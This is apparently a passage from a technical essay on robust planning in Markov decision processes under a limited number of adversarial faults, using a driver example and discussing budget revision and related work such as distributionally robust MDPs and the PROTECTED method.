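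The driver could use a similar idea with a target of 50, for example by tossing a weighted coin before the run to choose between always going fast, with probability 0.58, and always taking the safe road. The expected return is then 50 without strikes and falls by at most 5.8 per strike, to 15 after six, while a driver who always goes fast loses 10 per strike.

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) shows that, under common convexity assumptions, satisficing amounts to ordinary robust optimisation in another form. The paper's own method measures the gap between a decision's worst case and the best achievable worst case at every level of uncertainty, and controls the gaps at all levels together. It covers single decisions, not MDPs, but the same comparison can be made for the driver. Over budgets from 0 to 6, the largest gap is 36 for always going fast, 24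 for always taking the safe road, and 16 for the driver with a floor of 24.

### Revising the budget during the run

The probabilistic rule assumes that faults are independent, so past faults do not help predict how many are still to come. A countdown, however, allows fewer future faults after each one that occurs. If six faults occur in the first 50 of 100 steps, a policy planned for six treats the second half as safe, although at 2% per step, one more fault is expected on average. Applying the rule again to the remaining 50 steps gives 4.6, so the planner should reset the budget to 4. Raising the count from $d$ to $d'$ lowers the guarantee for the rest of the run from $v_t(s,d)$ to $v_t(s,d')$, but the agent keeps guarding against faults.

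If faults are random, it is reasonable to lower the budget after a quiet period. This is dangerous with an attacker because the attacker may be saving interventions for later. A planner that cannot tell which it faces should raise the budget if needed but never lower it.

The planner could also try to prepare for several possible limits in advance. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested uncertainty sets, each with its own confidence level, and shows that the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with a single set. Grand-Clément proves a related reduction for transition probabilities that are drawn afresh at each step and independently across states. The reduction works because only the averages of these probabilities matter. An unknown $k$ does not fit this case because it stays the same for the whole run. Grand-Clément notes that planning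 for transition probabilities that are drawn once and then kept fixed is intractable in general, even with two possibilities.

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) introduces PROTECTED, a method that builds a small set of policies before deployment instead of one policy for every case. No policy in the set is worse than another against every attack. During use, the method shifts weight towards the policies that are doing well against the current attacker. On simulated robots, this improved performance with and without attacks, including when the attacker changed its behaviour. But the method has to observe an attack before it can respond, so it offers little protection against an attacker whose first few interventions cause permanent damage.
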